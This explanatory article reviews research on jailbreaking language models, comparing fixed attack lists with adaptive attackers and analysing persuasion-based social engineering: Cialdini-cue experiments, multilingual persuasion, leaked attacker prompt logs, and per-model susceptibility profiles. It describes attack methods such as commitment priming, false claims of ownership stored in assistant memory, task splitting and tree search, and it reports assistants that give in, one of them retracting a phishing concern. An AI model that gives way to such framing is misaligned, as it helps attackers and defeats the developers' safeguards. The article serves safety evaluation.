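# Adaptive Social-Engineering Attacks on Language Models Compared with Fixed Attack Lists

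## What are fixed and adaptive tests of a language model?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Chat assistants built on these models talk to almost anybody about almost anything, but their developers do not want them to help with every request. After a model has learned to write, developers therefore give it safety training, in which they collect examples or ratings of good and bad answers and adjust the model towards the good ones. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that this training often leaves the model with a refusal mechanism, by which it identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. Many developers also add filters, which are separate programs that check the text going into and coming out of the model.

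A language model may refuse a plainly worded request but comply when the user encodes it, puts it in a story or argues for it. Testers can measure how often this happens with a fixed attack list or an adaptive attacker. A fixed attack list is a set of attack texts written before the test and sent unchanged to every model. An adaptive attacker is a person or program that changes its next attempt based on the target model's replies or defences.

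### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and red-teaming

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attacker works against, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) uses "prompt injection" more broadly. It includes "direct" prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user and tries to override the instructions of whoever built the application.

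Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The red-teamer may be a specialist, a volunteer or another language model, and usually starts from an attack goal, which is the forbidden result the attack is meant to produce. A single-turn attack puts everything into one message, while a multi-turn attack spreads the work over a conversation, often in steps that look harmless individually, so that its purpose becomes clear only late. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack a small Italian-language model and collected 1,364 conversations, which averaged just under three adversarial messages each.

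Much of what these students tried was social engineering, a term from computer security for getting a target to do what it should refuse by persuasion or deception rather than by a technical exploit. The target used to be a person, such as a clerk who resets a password for a caller claiming to be the boss. An attacker can use the same strategies on a model, such as claiming authority, getting a small commitment first, or using flattery. Giarrusso and colleagues suggest that these strategies work because models learn from human dialogue and pick up its patterns of influence. That explanation is plausible, but collecting successful attacks does not test it.

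### Counting successes

Each test needs a judge to decide whether a reply counts as a success for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a trained classifier, a second language model with written instructions, or a simple search for stock refusal phrases. Judges apply different standards. Mazeika and colleagues count a reply as a success if the model clearly tried to do the forbidden thing, even if the computer code it wrote would not run, because they want to measure the model's willingness separately from its skill. Other judges ask whether the output could plausibly cause harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on identical outputs and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge.

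The usual summary is the attack success rate, or ASR. For one goal $y$, one attack method $g$ and one target model $f$, HarmBench defines it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i), y\big)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the test inputs that the method produces for that goal, $f(x_i)$ is the model's reply to one of them, and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The denominator in this formula is the number of attempts. Plenty of studies divide by the number of goals instead and count a goal as achieved if any attempt at it worked.

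Suppose a tester makes 10 attempts at each of 20 goals, and the judge counts 12 of the 200 attempts as successes. The ASR by attempts is 12/200, or 6%. If the 12 successes fall on 8 different goals, the ASR by goals is 8/20, or 40%. If they fall on only 2 goals, it is 10%. The 6% is the average chance of success for an attacker with a single attempt, and the 40% is the share of goals that an attacker with ten attempts at each can achieve. Those ten attempts are the attack budget, which is the most an attacker may use on one goal, measured in attempts, turns, hours or money.

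The attacker in this example doesn't need to learn anything. Sending more of the same can raise the figure counted by goals, so a model may look worse in a test with a large budget than in one with a small budget, even if neither attacker adapts. An adaptive attacker's attempts are also not interchangeable, since it sends a fifth message only because the first four failed. For this reason, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) records the number of queries used on each goal alongside the outcome. One of its sample records shows 30 queries used on a single goal, with five needed to reach the jailbreak.

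### Goals and attack texts

A test can be called "fixed" because it uses a fixed list of goals or because it uses a fixed list of texts to pursue them. The names of well-known benchmarks tend to obscure this difference. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, fix the goals. Each goal is a one-line description of something the model should not do, and it doesn't specify how an attacker will try to make the model do it.

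Mazeika and colleagues wrote 510 such goals, 400 of them in text alone and 110 involving images, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. The methods ranged from sending the request undisguised, or inside jailbreaks that people had already written, to using a language model to propose an attack and rewrite it based on the target's responses. None of the attacks worked on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one of them. The researchers also trained one model to resist GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters to append to a request. GCG's ASR was 5.9% against this model, compared with 31.8% against a version of Llama 2 that had been among the most robust. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including two in which a language model does the rewriting.

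JailbreakBench has only 100 goals and keeps them apart from an archive of attack texts that worked in earlier experiments. With the goals held constant, its results for Llama 2 show how much depends on the attack:

- The most popular template from a public collection of jailbreaks failed on all 100 goals.
- GCG, run afresh for each goal, succeeded on 3%.
- A method combining a prompt template with random search succeeded on 90%.

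A statement that Llama 2 "scored 3% on JailbreakBench" would therefore be almost meaningless without the name of the attack. These figures are also weak evidence that adaptation alone makes an attack effective. GCG tunes its text to the target, yet it almost never succeeded. The random search started from a template that people had optimised by hand and a string computed in advance, so part of its 90% success rate comes from that preparation.

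The archive can be used for fixed-list testing. Chao and colleagues used it this way to test several defences, replaying texts that had worked on undefended models after switching the defence on. They call this possibly the simplest type of evaluation. It gives only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate, because an attacker who knows about the defence can always replay the old texts and then try something else.

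### What an attack says and how the attacker produces it

Attacks also differ in their content. Some disguise the text, for instance by encoding a request, misspelling it or translating it into a rare language. Others keep the text readable but change the social situation, for instance by assigning a role, claiming a credential or appealing for help. NIST gives a reason to treat these as different weaknesses. Disguised text falls outside what safety training covered, but the model can still understand it. Role-play creates a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Giarrusso and colleagues, who sort jailbreaks into seven families, also separate persuasion and impersonation from encoding and obfuscation.

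The other property is whether the attack's author finished it before the test began or revises it after each reply. All four combinations of the two properties occur.

| | Written beforehand | Revised after each reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Disguised text** | An encoded request, or a character string found on one model and sent to others | A program that alters a string, checks the target's response and keeps the changes that help |
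| **Social framing** | A role-play template from a public collection, or a persuasive message sent once | A person or an attacker model that chooses the next appeal in view of the last refusal |

People forget the lower left cell, which covers persuasive messages sent once, without feedback. These are social engineering, but they are not adaptive. An experiment that sends a thousand such messages and tabulates which strategy did best measures persuasion, but not what an attacker could do by noticing that flattery isn't working and switching to something else. In the upper right cell, the attacker keeps adapting but does not use persuasion.

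The number of turns also doesn't determine whether an attack is fixed or adaptive. A tester can write a ten-turn conversation in advance and send the same messages however the model answers, which is a fixed attack. An attack is adaptive if an attacker model rewrites one message over several rounds, even though each version is a single turn. NIST describes a well-known method, Crescendo, that is both multi-turn and adaptive. It begins with seemingly benign messages and works towards the goal step by step. Its inventors first carried it out by hand, then automated it with a second language model.

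The table simplifies the attacks. Red-teamers mix techniques within one message, and some of the seven families, such as overloading the model with a long and confusing task, fit neither row well.

### Where the two kinds of test came from

The laboratories first used human attackers to test their models. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports human attacks on models of three sizes and four types. Among models trained on human feedback, larger models were harder to attack, while the other types showed no trend with size. Two years later, Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within the model families they tested. Anthropic also released its record of 38,961 attacks for others to study. Meanwhile, hobbyists were posting jailbreaks that had worked for them, and websites began collecting them.

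Both sources supplied ready-made lists. A human red-teamer talking with a model almost inevitably adapts to its replies, but the attack becomes a fixed text once somebody writes it down and sends it to a different model. A fixed text can also stop working over time. Chao and colleagues suspect that the template in their tests failed on OpenAI's models because the company had patched it after it became popular.

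Researchers had already found a similar problem with tests of image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person sees the same thing while the classifier gives the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten published methods for detecting such pictures. One detector, trained on images of handwritten digits, caught 98.5% of the altered images when the attack was not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack algorithm against the model with the detector built in. It succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger. Attacks tailored in this way defeated all ten methods.

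*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an adversary constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. An adaptive attacker may adapt to the defence in this way before sending any messages, adapt to the model's replies during the attack, or do both. The paper also recommends trying many attacks and scoring each image by the most successful one, which is the equivalent for images of counting by goals. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

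Adopting the rule did not fix the problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose designers had tested them adaptively rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then took thirteen of these defences and got past every one. Designers had commonly reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out what attack their own defence required, so in practice they were testing against a known attack.

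Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve recent defences for language models, complain that designers have returned to fixed tests, using sets of old prompts. They consider this worse than the image field's practice a decade earlier. However, attacks on image classifiers are easier to score and to find. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong label and the change to the image stays within a measured limit, so no judge is needed. Algorithms that need little computation find such changes reliably. Attackers of language models had no method this reliable when Nasr and colleagues wrote.

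Some teams now run both kinds of test. For *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), a security team supplemented two benchmarks of published attacks with about 15,000 generated attack prompts and a version of Crescendo, in which one model attacks for up to 20 turns and another judges. The paper reports results as robustness (1 minus ASR), so higher is better. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports both kinds of result for a new defence. Fixed attacks held back from its development succeeded less than 3% of the time on average on both models tested, while the strongest of six adaptive attacks reached 7.5% on one model and 5% on the other. The gap is hard to interpret because it compares an average with a maximum. The defence's designers also chose which adaptive attacks to run, as did the designers of most of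 the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues got past.

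## Which persuasion strategies raise compliance, and by how much?

Persuasive messages that a tester writes once and sends without feedback are the easiest form of social engineering to study, because every model gets the same words. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, May 2026) reports a controlled experiment of 126,000 conversations in which researchers asked three assistants how to make regulated drugs, with or without a persuasive cue. The cues were based on the seven principles of persuasion developed by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who co-authored the paper. The models complied in 35.3% of the conversations without a cue and 51.3% of those with one.

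### How the experiment worked

The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three ran with reasoning on, which means they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

To choose the drugs, the researchers took substances from the US federal drug schedules and a list of regulated precursor chemicals and grouped them by type. They tried the plain request for each candidate, then picked one from each of six groups, considering only those for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, because there is little to compare when a model refuses every time. But it means 35.3% is not the rate at which these models help with drug synthesis in general.

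Requests in that middle band may also be rare. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took requests that six models had refused, excluded the plainly harmful ones, and repeated each of the rest four times. Depending on the model, only 1.9% to 15.0% of them drew a mixture of refusals and answers.

The drug experiment used one pair of prompts for each principle. The treatment prompt contained the cue, and the researchers wrote the control prompt to resemble it in length, tone and context. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt 500 times, which gives $3 \times 6 \times 7 \times 2 \times 500 = 126{,}000$ conversations. Each percentage below is calculated from 9,000 of them.

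| Principle | What the treatment prompt changes | Control | Treatment | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model first answers an easier, related question | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | A relative asks, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | Other people commonly do the same thing | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | A famous expert asks, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
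| Scarcity | Time is about to run out | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has taken more trouble to help the model | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Commitment pulls the average up a good deal. The other six lifts average about 12 points.

Newer models often hedge, so the researchers sorted replies into three levels: refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Partially compliant replies named ingredients but left out details such as quantities and temperatures. The headline rates seem to count partial and full compliance together, since *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) says the control group complied "in some capacity" 35.3% of the time. If so, fewer than 51.3% of the persuasive conversations probably ended in a usable recipe.

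The judge was another language model. Two people rated a sample of 70 conversations, and the judge's ratings correlated with theirs at about 0.73, where 1 would be perfect. Because the sample was small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.8. The judge could also be consistently too lenient and still correlate strongly with the human ratings.

Errors of this kind matter less for the lift than for the rates themselves. Suppose that the judge passes a share $s$ of the real successes and, by mistake, a share $e$ of the real refusals, and that both shares are the same for control and treatment prompts. Then

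$$\text{measured lift} = (s - e) \times \text{true lift}$$

Since $s - e$ cannot exceed 1, judge errors that occur at the same rates for both sets of prompts can only shrink the measured lift. A false lift would arise only if the judge more often overscored replies to the persuasive prompts, for instance by mistaking a friendlier refusal for partial help.

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant, but their sizes vary a lot around the averages. Jordan gives the commitment result for GPT-5 mini alone, where replies other than refusals rose from 32.7% to 65.8%. The pooled figures are 47% and 83%, so the other two models must have averaged roughly 54% and 92%. An article in Knowledge at Wharton, a magazine of the business school where several of the researchers work, reports a much larger rise. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from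 6% to 66% on one steroid when the person asking was a relative instead of a stranger. Unity's 22-point lift is an average over 18 combinations of model and substance, including this one, so the other 17 must average about 20 points.

According to the same article, persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance. The pooled rates give an odds ratio of about 1.9, although a regression that compares results within each model and substance could produce a larger one. The compliance rate itself rose by less than half, since doubling the odds does not double the rate.

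### The table does not rank the principles

Compliance with the seven control prompts ranges from 19% to 57%, even though they all request the same six substances from the same three models and none is supposed to contain its principle's cue. This variation suggests that the surrounding words affect compliance too. The 38-point spread is larger than any lift in the table.

Some of the controls are themselves persuasive. The social-proof control already presents the synthesis as a normal topic in university chemistry, and the treatment adds only that students commonly look into it. The scarcity control looks like a message from one computer program to another. Those two have the highest compliance rates among the controls, and the models may well have treated such requests as more ordinary than a question from a stranger.

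The control for commitment is the question alone, and the models complied with it 47% of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority, reciprocity and liking got 35%, 31% and 26%, so an attacker would have done better to ask the plain question. Unity was about level with the plain question at 45%, and only scarcity, social proof and commitment did better.

The matched pairs are still valid for isolating the cue. They show that when somebody in a story is asking, the model responds differently to a relative than to a stranger. But part of the increase in compliance may come from the stranger making the model more cautious. The plain question is therefore a better baseline for measuring what an attacker gains by using the message at all, and Jordan insists on it for the same reason.

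Commitment performs well on either comparison. Its treatment includes an earlier exchange that the control lacks, but Jordan's experiment makes it unlikely that any friendly exchange would have the same effect. The experiment included the same three models and asked them for critical opinions about types of institution. When they first answered a harmless factual question on the topic, compliance with the later request fell from 46.0% to 11.5% on GPT-5 mini, from 29.8% to 0.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 14.2% to 3.7% on Gemini 3 Flash. The evidence is indirect because these requests were very different from drug synthesis, but it suggests that commitment works only when the model has already given an answer of the same kind as the forbidden one.

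The large number of conversations does little to show how much the results depend on the prompts' wording. Each model's result for each principle compares 3,000 control conversations with 3,000 treatment conversations, enough to make a lift of about 2.5 points statistically significant if the conversations are treated as independent. But running a prompt 500 times only shows precisely how a model responds to that prompt, not how it would respond to a different piece of flattery. The claim that flattery works is based on one pair of prompts, and all 21 increases in compliance come from the same seven pairs.

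Those seven pairs were also not a random sample of persuasive messages. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models comply much less when they detect a tactic, so for scarcity the researchers hid the time pressure in a long list of dull details. The final messages were fixed, but their writers had adapted to the models beforehand. The experiment is good evidence that somebody who works at it can find a version of each principle that raises compliance over a matched control. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary user's first attempt would do the same.

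Meincke and colleagues say their results should not serve as a general ranking, because the effects depend so much on how they worded each principle. To rank the principles, an experiment would need dozens of independently written prompts for each one, the plain question as a common control, and the prompt as the unit of analysis.

### The larger effect in the 2025 pilot

*Call Me A Jerk* (2025), a smaller study by the same team, tested GPT-4o mini, an older model that does not reason before answering. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0% (33.4% to 72.1% in the team's later account). The increase was 39 points in 2025 and 16 points in 2026, and some of that difference may reflect progress in safety training.

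The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why persuasion increased compliance less in the later one. The pilot used one model, different prompts, and two requests, for an insult and for the synthesis of a regulated anaesthetic. The later study dropped the insult, chose its substances from the middle band, and graded partial answers separately. All three of its models had reasoning on, with no comparison group that had it off, so the smaller increase cannot be attributed to reasoning.

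Meincke and colleagues' figures don't really support their suggestion that the insult made the pilot easier. Averaged over the seven principles, compliance with the insult request rose from 28% to about 68%. If the two requests had equal shares of the conversations, compliance with the drug request must have risen from about 39% to 76%, which is nearly the same increase. The change of model, substance or prompt is a more likely cause.

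The order of the principles also changed. For insults in the pilot, scarcity had the second-largest lift, from 13% to 85%. Social proof had the smallest, from 90% to 96%, but compliance with its control prompt was already so high that there was almost no room for improvement. In 2026, scarcity raised compliance by only 9 points, and social proof had the third-largest lift. Commitment had the largest lift both times, from 19% to 100% in the pilot. It is the only principle for which the two studies together provide decent evidence, and that evidence is limited to this team's way of implementing it.

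### Why persuasion might work

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it resembles a human response without implying human feelings. Like Giarrusso and colleagues, they suggest that models pick up patterns of influence from human text. They also suggest that human raters then strengthen those patterns by rewarding answers that seem polite and cooperative. They say they don't know whether this is the cause.

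Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if the user cites a survey of people saying it should, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. This fits the idea that models get this susceptibility from human text, since a general tendency to follow the majority would apply to both surveys. But a model might also have learned that human opinion is the better guide to what users want.

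Part of the effect may come from what the prompts reveal about the user's purpose rather than from social pressure. A request that looks like coursework is more likely to be innocent than the same request with no context, so a model that estimates the user's purpose should answer it more often, even if flattery and family ties had no influence on it. The two smallest lifts fit this explanation, because they came from liking and reciprocity, whose cues apply social pressure but reveal almost nothing about purpose. Unity fits it badly, because it had the second-largest lift even though a request from a relative is not much evidence of an innocent purpose. Both results are weak evidence, since each principle was tested with only one pair of prompts. Prompts that vary social pressure and evidence of purpose independently would separate the two explanations.

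The role of human feedback is harder to test. A model that has only learned to predict text has no trained refusal for persuasion to overcome, so comparing models before and after safety training would not show whether human feedback makes them easier to persuade. Researchers would have to train two copies of one model to refuse the same requests, reward only one for being agreeable, and test whether persuasion works better on that copy.

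If the parahuman account is right, other techniques that work on people should also work on models. Jordan tested the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, is turned down, and then asks for less. It has a small but reliable effect on people. In Jordan's experiment, the user made a modest request for a critical opinion after the model had refused an extreme version. Compared with asking directly, this lowered compliance by 16.0 points on Claude Haiku 4.5, while the changes on GPT-5 mini (up 5.2) and Gemini 3 Flash (down 2.2) were not statistically significant. Seven other human techniques had all raised compliance on these three models. Door-in-the-face raised compliance on four other Anthropic models, including by 36.5 points on Opus 5.

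This is evidence against the broad claim that language models as a class respond to social influence as people do, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that they have picked up some human patterns. The effect in humans also depends on conditions such as whether the request is for a good cause, and Jordan's 60 requests are all of one narrow type.

### Forty techniques in five languages

Cialdini's principles are one way to classify persuasion. Before the Wharton experiments, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compiled a taxonomy of 40 techniques for attacking language models, including appeals to logic and emotion and outright deception, and used it to rewrite harmful requests as persuasive ones. Other testers have since borrowed from it. The taxonomy reduces each technique to a single message. Jordan points out that this distorts door-in-the-face, which in the taxonomy has no real refusal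 for the attacker to retreat from and ranks near the bottom.

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) applied six techniques from this taxonomy to 300 harmful questions. A language model rewrote the questions, and Google Translate translated the results into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Including the English versions, this produced 9,000 prompts. The researchers sent each prompt once to each of five openly available models. The ASR here is the share of prompts whose replies a judge scored 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

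Averaged over the five models and the four Indian languages, the techniques came out fairly close together:

| Technique | Meaning | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Authority endorsement | Citing experts or institutions | 70.5% |
| Logical appeal | Giving a rational justification | 69.1% |
| Misrepresentation | Disguising the purpose as harmless | 67.6% |
| Anchoring | Opening with a neutral statement that colours what follows | 66.5% |
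| Priming | Building up a context that invites cooperation | 64.8% |
| Confirmation bias | Asking the model to agree with a stated belief | 57.3% |

Authority ranked first in Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi but fifth of the six strategies in English, where misrepresentation led with 73.8%. So the ranking of strategies depends on language as well as wording. Confirmation bias ranked last in all five languages.

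These rates are also hard to interpret as effects of persuasion without knowing how the models respond to the same questions asked plainly. Mondal and colleagues also sent the plain questions to three of the models. Persuasion raised the ASR by an average of 39.1 points on Qwen3-8B and 31.6 on Gemma3-4B, but only 11.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, which often complied with the plain questions. A small increase may mean that a model is hard to persuade, or that it already complies so often that its ASR has little room to rise.

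Some of the increase in compliance may come from a change in what the prompt requests. Adding an academic purpose can turn a demand for instructions into a request for an explanation. Jordan deliberately made this change to 265 prompts that models had refused at least some of the time, and 263 of the new versions got an answer on every attempt. Mondal and colleagues limited the problem by checking that their example rewrites kept the original meaning and by using a judge that scores the harm in the reply. A control that rewrites each question at the same length without persuasion would measure how large the problem is.

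The attack success rate (ASR) was 72.3% in Hindi, between 66% and 67% in English, Bengali and Marathi, and 58.6% in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues think the models are often just worse at Punjabi and write replies too short or muddled to count as harmful, so the lower rate may not mean they are safer in that language. When a model was told to reply in English to Punjabi prompts about illegal activity, the ASR rose from 68.9% to 82.2%.

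That is a good test, but the added instruction could have made the model more likely to comply. An instruction to answer in Punjabi would have been a useful control. The breakdown of replies supports the explanation better for some models than for others. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 3.4% of the Punjabi prompts outright and gave partial help on another 24.6%, which looks like failed attempts to comply. Llama-3-Nanda-10B, trained mainly in Hindi and English, had an ASR of only 23.2% in Punjabi, but it explicitly refused 55% of the prompts, which weak language skill alone does not explain.

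On 100 replies per language, the judge's ASR was 4 to 8 points higher than the human annotators' in every language. Differences of that size between techniques or languages are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, and only confirmation bias and Punjabi differ clearly from the results closest to them.

### What attackers wrote in practice

Experimenters choose their techniques from psychology textbooks, and real attackers may use others. In August 2026, Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, described prompt logs and other files that people misusing AI had left behind, in *Keep going bro you've got this*. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the material online, including prompt histories from the coding tools Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

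One of the most common approaches Talos found was simply to claim ownership of the equipment in question, and in many cases the model accepted the claim without proof. Other users described their work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Some stored a blanket statement of permission in the assistant's long-term memory to avoid repeating it in each session. Others split a suspicious job into pieces that looked harmless separately, which is closer to concealment than persuasion, but Talos found no elaborate encoding.

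A false claim of permission asserts something that would make the request legitimate if it were true, and the assistant usually can't check it. The closest match in the 40-technique taxonomy is misrepresentation. None of Cialdini's seven principles covers false claims of permission, so the Wharton experiment, though large, leaves out what may be the most common strategy in use.

The logs support only a tentative conclusion. Talos gives no counts by technique and no success rates, and its sample consists of people who carelessly left their files exposed. More skilled attackers could be using methods that don't appear in it. The claims also failed in some cases. Several times the model required proof of authorisation, and one user whose assistant kept refusing switched to a model without safety training, which completed the task.

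The logs record how users respond to an assistant's objection, which single-message experiments leave out. In one case, the operator of a bulk email system asked an assistant whether his mailings were legal. It replied that they came close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up. When he argued the legal point, the assistant partly conceded but kept its main objection. He then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site. The assistant reversed its assessment and offered an innocent explanation for the file names that contradicted his claim.

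## Do different assistants give way to different strategies?

The cues in the Wharton experiment raised compliance on all three assistants, but by widely varying amounts. One model may refuse more than another whatever the user tries, or the models may have different weak points, so that flattery works on one and a claim of authority on another. A susceptibility profile, which breaks down attack success rates on a model by persuasion strategy and kind of harm, is more useful than a single score only if the weak points differ.

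To separate the two, let $r_{ms}$ be the ASR of strategy $s$ against model $m$, and write

$$r_{ms} = \mu + a_m + b_s + c_{ms}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all models and strategies, $a_m$ is how much easier model $m$ is to attack than the average model, $b_s$ is how much better strategy $s$ works than the average strategy, and $c_{ms}$ is the remainder. If $c_{ms}$ is zero for every model and strategy, all models have the same ranking of strategies, and a profile adds no information beyond the overall score.

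### Three models from one developer

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three of Anthropic's models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1. The study comes from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, which released it in June 2026 and later revised it to add Fable 5.1. It uses 7,826 attack goals in ten categories of harm and 55 subcategories. An uncensored open model wrote the attacks, which belong to four families:

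- Tree search (TAP) tries several versions of a request, scores the target's replies and develops the most promising versions, for up to three steps.
- Iterative refinement (PAIR) rewrites a request after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds.
- One-shot persuasion (PAP) rewrites the request once, using human persuasion strategies, and gets no feedback from the target.
- Fixed disguises (h4rm3l) apply six ready-made changes to the request, including encodings and a stock role-play template.

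| Attack family | Uses the target's replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (some goals only) | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

These rates are per attempt, but the amount of work in an attempt varies between rows. A whole tree search counts as one attempt, and so does a single persuasive message, so part of the gap between search and persuasion may come from the number of messages. Each of a goal's six disguises counts as a separate attempt, which makes 46,956 attempts on each model. Even if the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 were all on different goals, the disguises would have achieved only 1.0% of the goals.

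Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 did equally badly against tree search, as the 0.23-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. Against persuasion, they were 4.6 points apart. The models therefore differ in which strategies work on them, and a single score for each model could not account for both results. On Fable 5.1, persuasion succeeded almost as often as a full search, and 18 times as often as it did on Fable 5, the model's immediate predecessor.

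Franco groups persuasion with the feedback-driven attacks and reports that the three families together produced 94% of the successes against Opus 4.8 and 97% against Fable 5. But the persuasive messages used no feedback, and without them the shares fall to 76% and 92%. Against Fable 5.1, persuasion produced 597 of the 1,282 successes, so the claim that adaptive attacks dominate does not hold for the newest model.

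Just over half of the successful searches succeeded in the first of three steps (247 of 477 against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1). The results table lists 393 and 685 successes, so these timing figures probably come from an earlier count. In tree search, the attacker usually writes its first batch of messages before seeing any reply. If that happened here, about half of the successes credited to adaptive search needed several tries but no feedback.

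Franco concludes that further iterations gain the attacker little. That is true within three steps, but the goals left after the first step are the harder ones, and a three-step search is poor evidence about an attacker who would continue for thirty.

### Blank replies

The three models also differ in how often they reply at all. Over the tree-search and persuasion attempts together, Opus 4.8 returned some text 91.0% of the time, Fable 5.1 76.4% and Fable 5 only 56.1%. A judge can't score a blank reply as harmful, so a model that often returns nothing will have a low ASR even if its other replies are no safer. The ASR is a product of two things:

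$$\mathrm{ASR} = P(\text{reply}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{reply})$$

Franco calculated the second factor by leaving the blank replies out of the denominator. Dividing the ASR by it gives the first factor.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: attempts that got a reply | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| Tree search: successes among those | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion: attempts that got a reply | 98% | 61% | 80% |
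| Persuasion: successes among those | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates on all three models, and nearly all of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 disappeared. The success rates for persuasion still differed widely. Franco infers that the models resist search about equally well once they reply, and that they differ mainly in how well they resist persuasive framing.

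The conclusion about persuasion is the firmer of the two. Leaving out blank replies means comparing the models on different prompts. Fable 5 replied to about half of the tree-search attempts, and Opus 4.8 replied to 84%. If Fable 5 returned blanks for the most blatant attempts, the ones it answered were a subtler set than those Opus 4.8 answered, and the similar success rates could be partly a coincidence. Comparing the models only on goals where all three replied would remove much of this problem.

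This kind of selection can't easily explain the persuasion gap. If Fable 5 had replied to every persuasive message, and had given way on the extra ones as often as Fable 5.1 did on the messages it answered, its ASR would have risen from 0.4% to about 4.1%, still well below Fable 5.1's 7.6%.

A company worried only about harmful output should look at the ASR over all attempts, because a blank reply stops an attacker as effectively as a written refusal. The rate among replies is more useful for working out why a model fails. It also gives developers reason to think that Fable 5's ASR may rise if they make it return fewer blank replies and change nothing else.

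There are good reasons to make a model less silent. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Franco's experiment used only harmful goals, so it can't measure how often Fable 5 would also stay silent on legitimate questions. The silence may not have come from the model itself, because a separate filter or a connection fault would also produce a blank reply.

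### Weak subject areas

With tree search and persuasion pooled, the attack success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest model. The subjects on which each model was weakest barely overlapped.

| Model | Subcategories with the highest ASR |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Phishing and ransomware (26.7%), exploit development (21.9%), evading age checks (19.8%) |
| Fable 5 | Misinformation (21.7%) |
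| Fable 5.1 | Psychological manipulation (45.6%), white-collar crime (31.7%), violence or gore (27.6%), insults and harassment (27.4%) |

No attack succeeded on exploit development against either Fable model. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models overall but the least robust on misinformation. The individual percentages warrant some caution because the subcategories have between 28 and 599 goals each, and the highest of 55 rates is probably partly due to chance.

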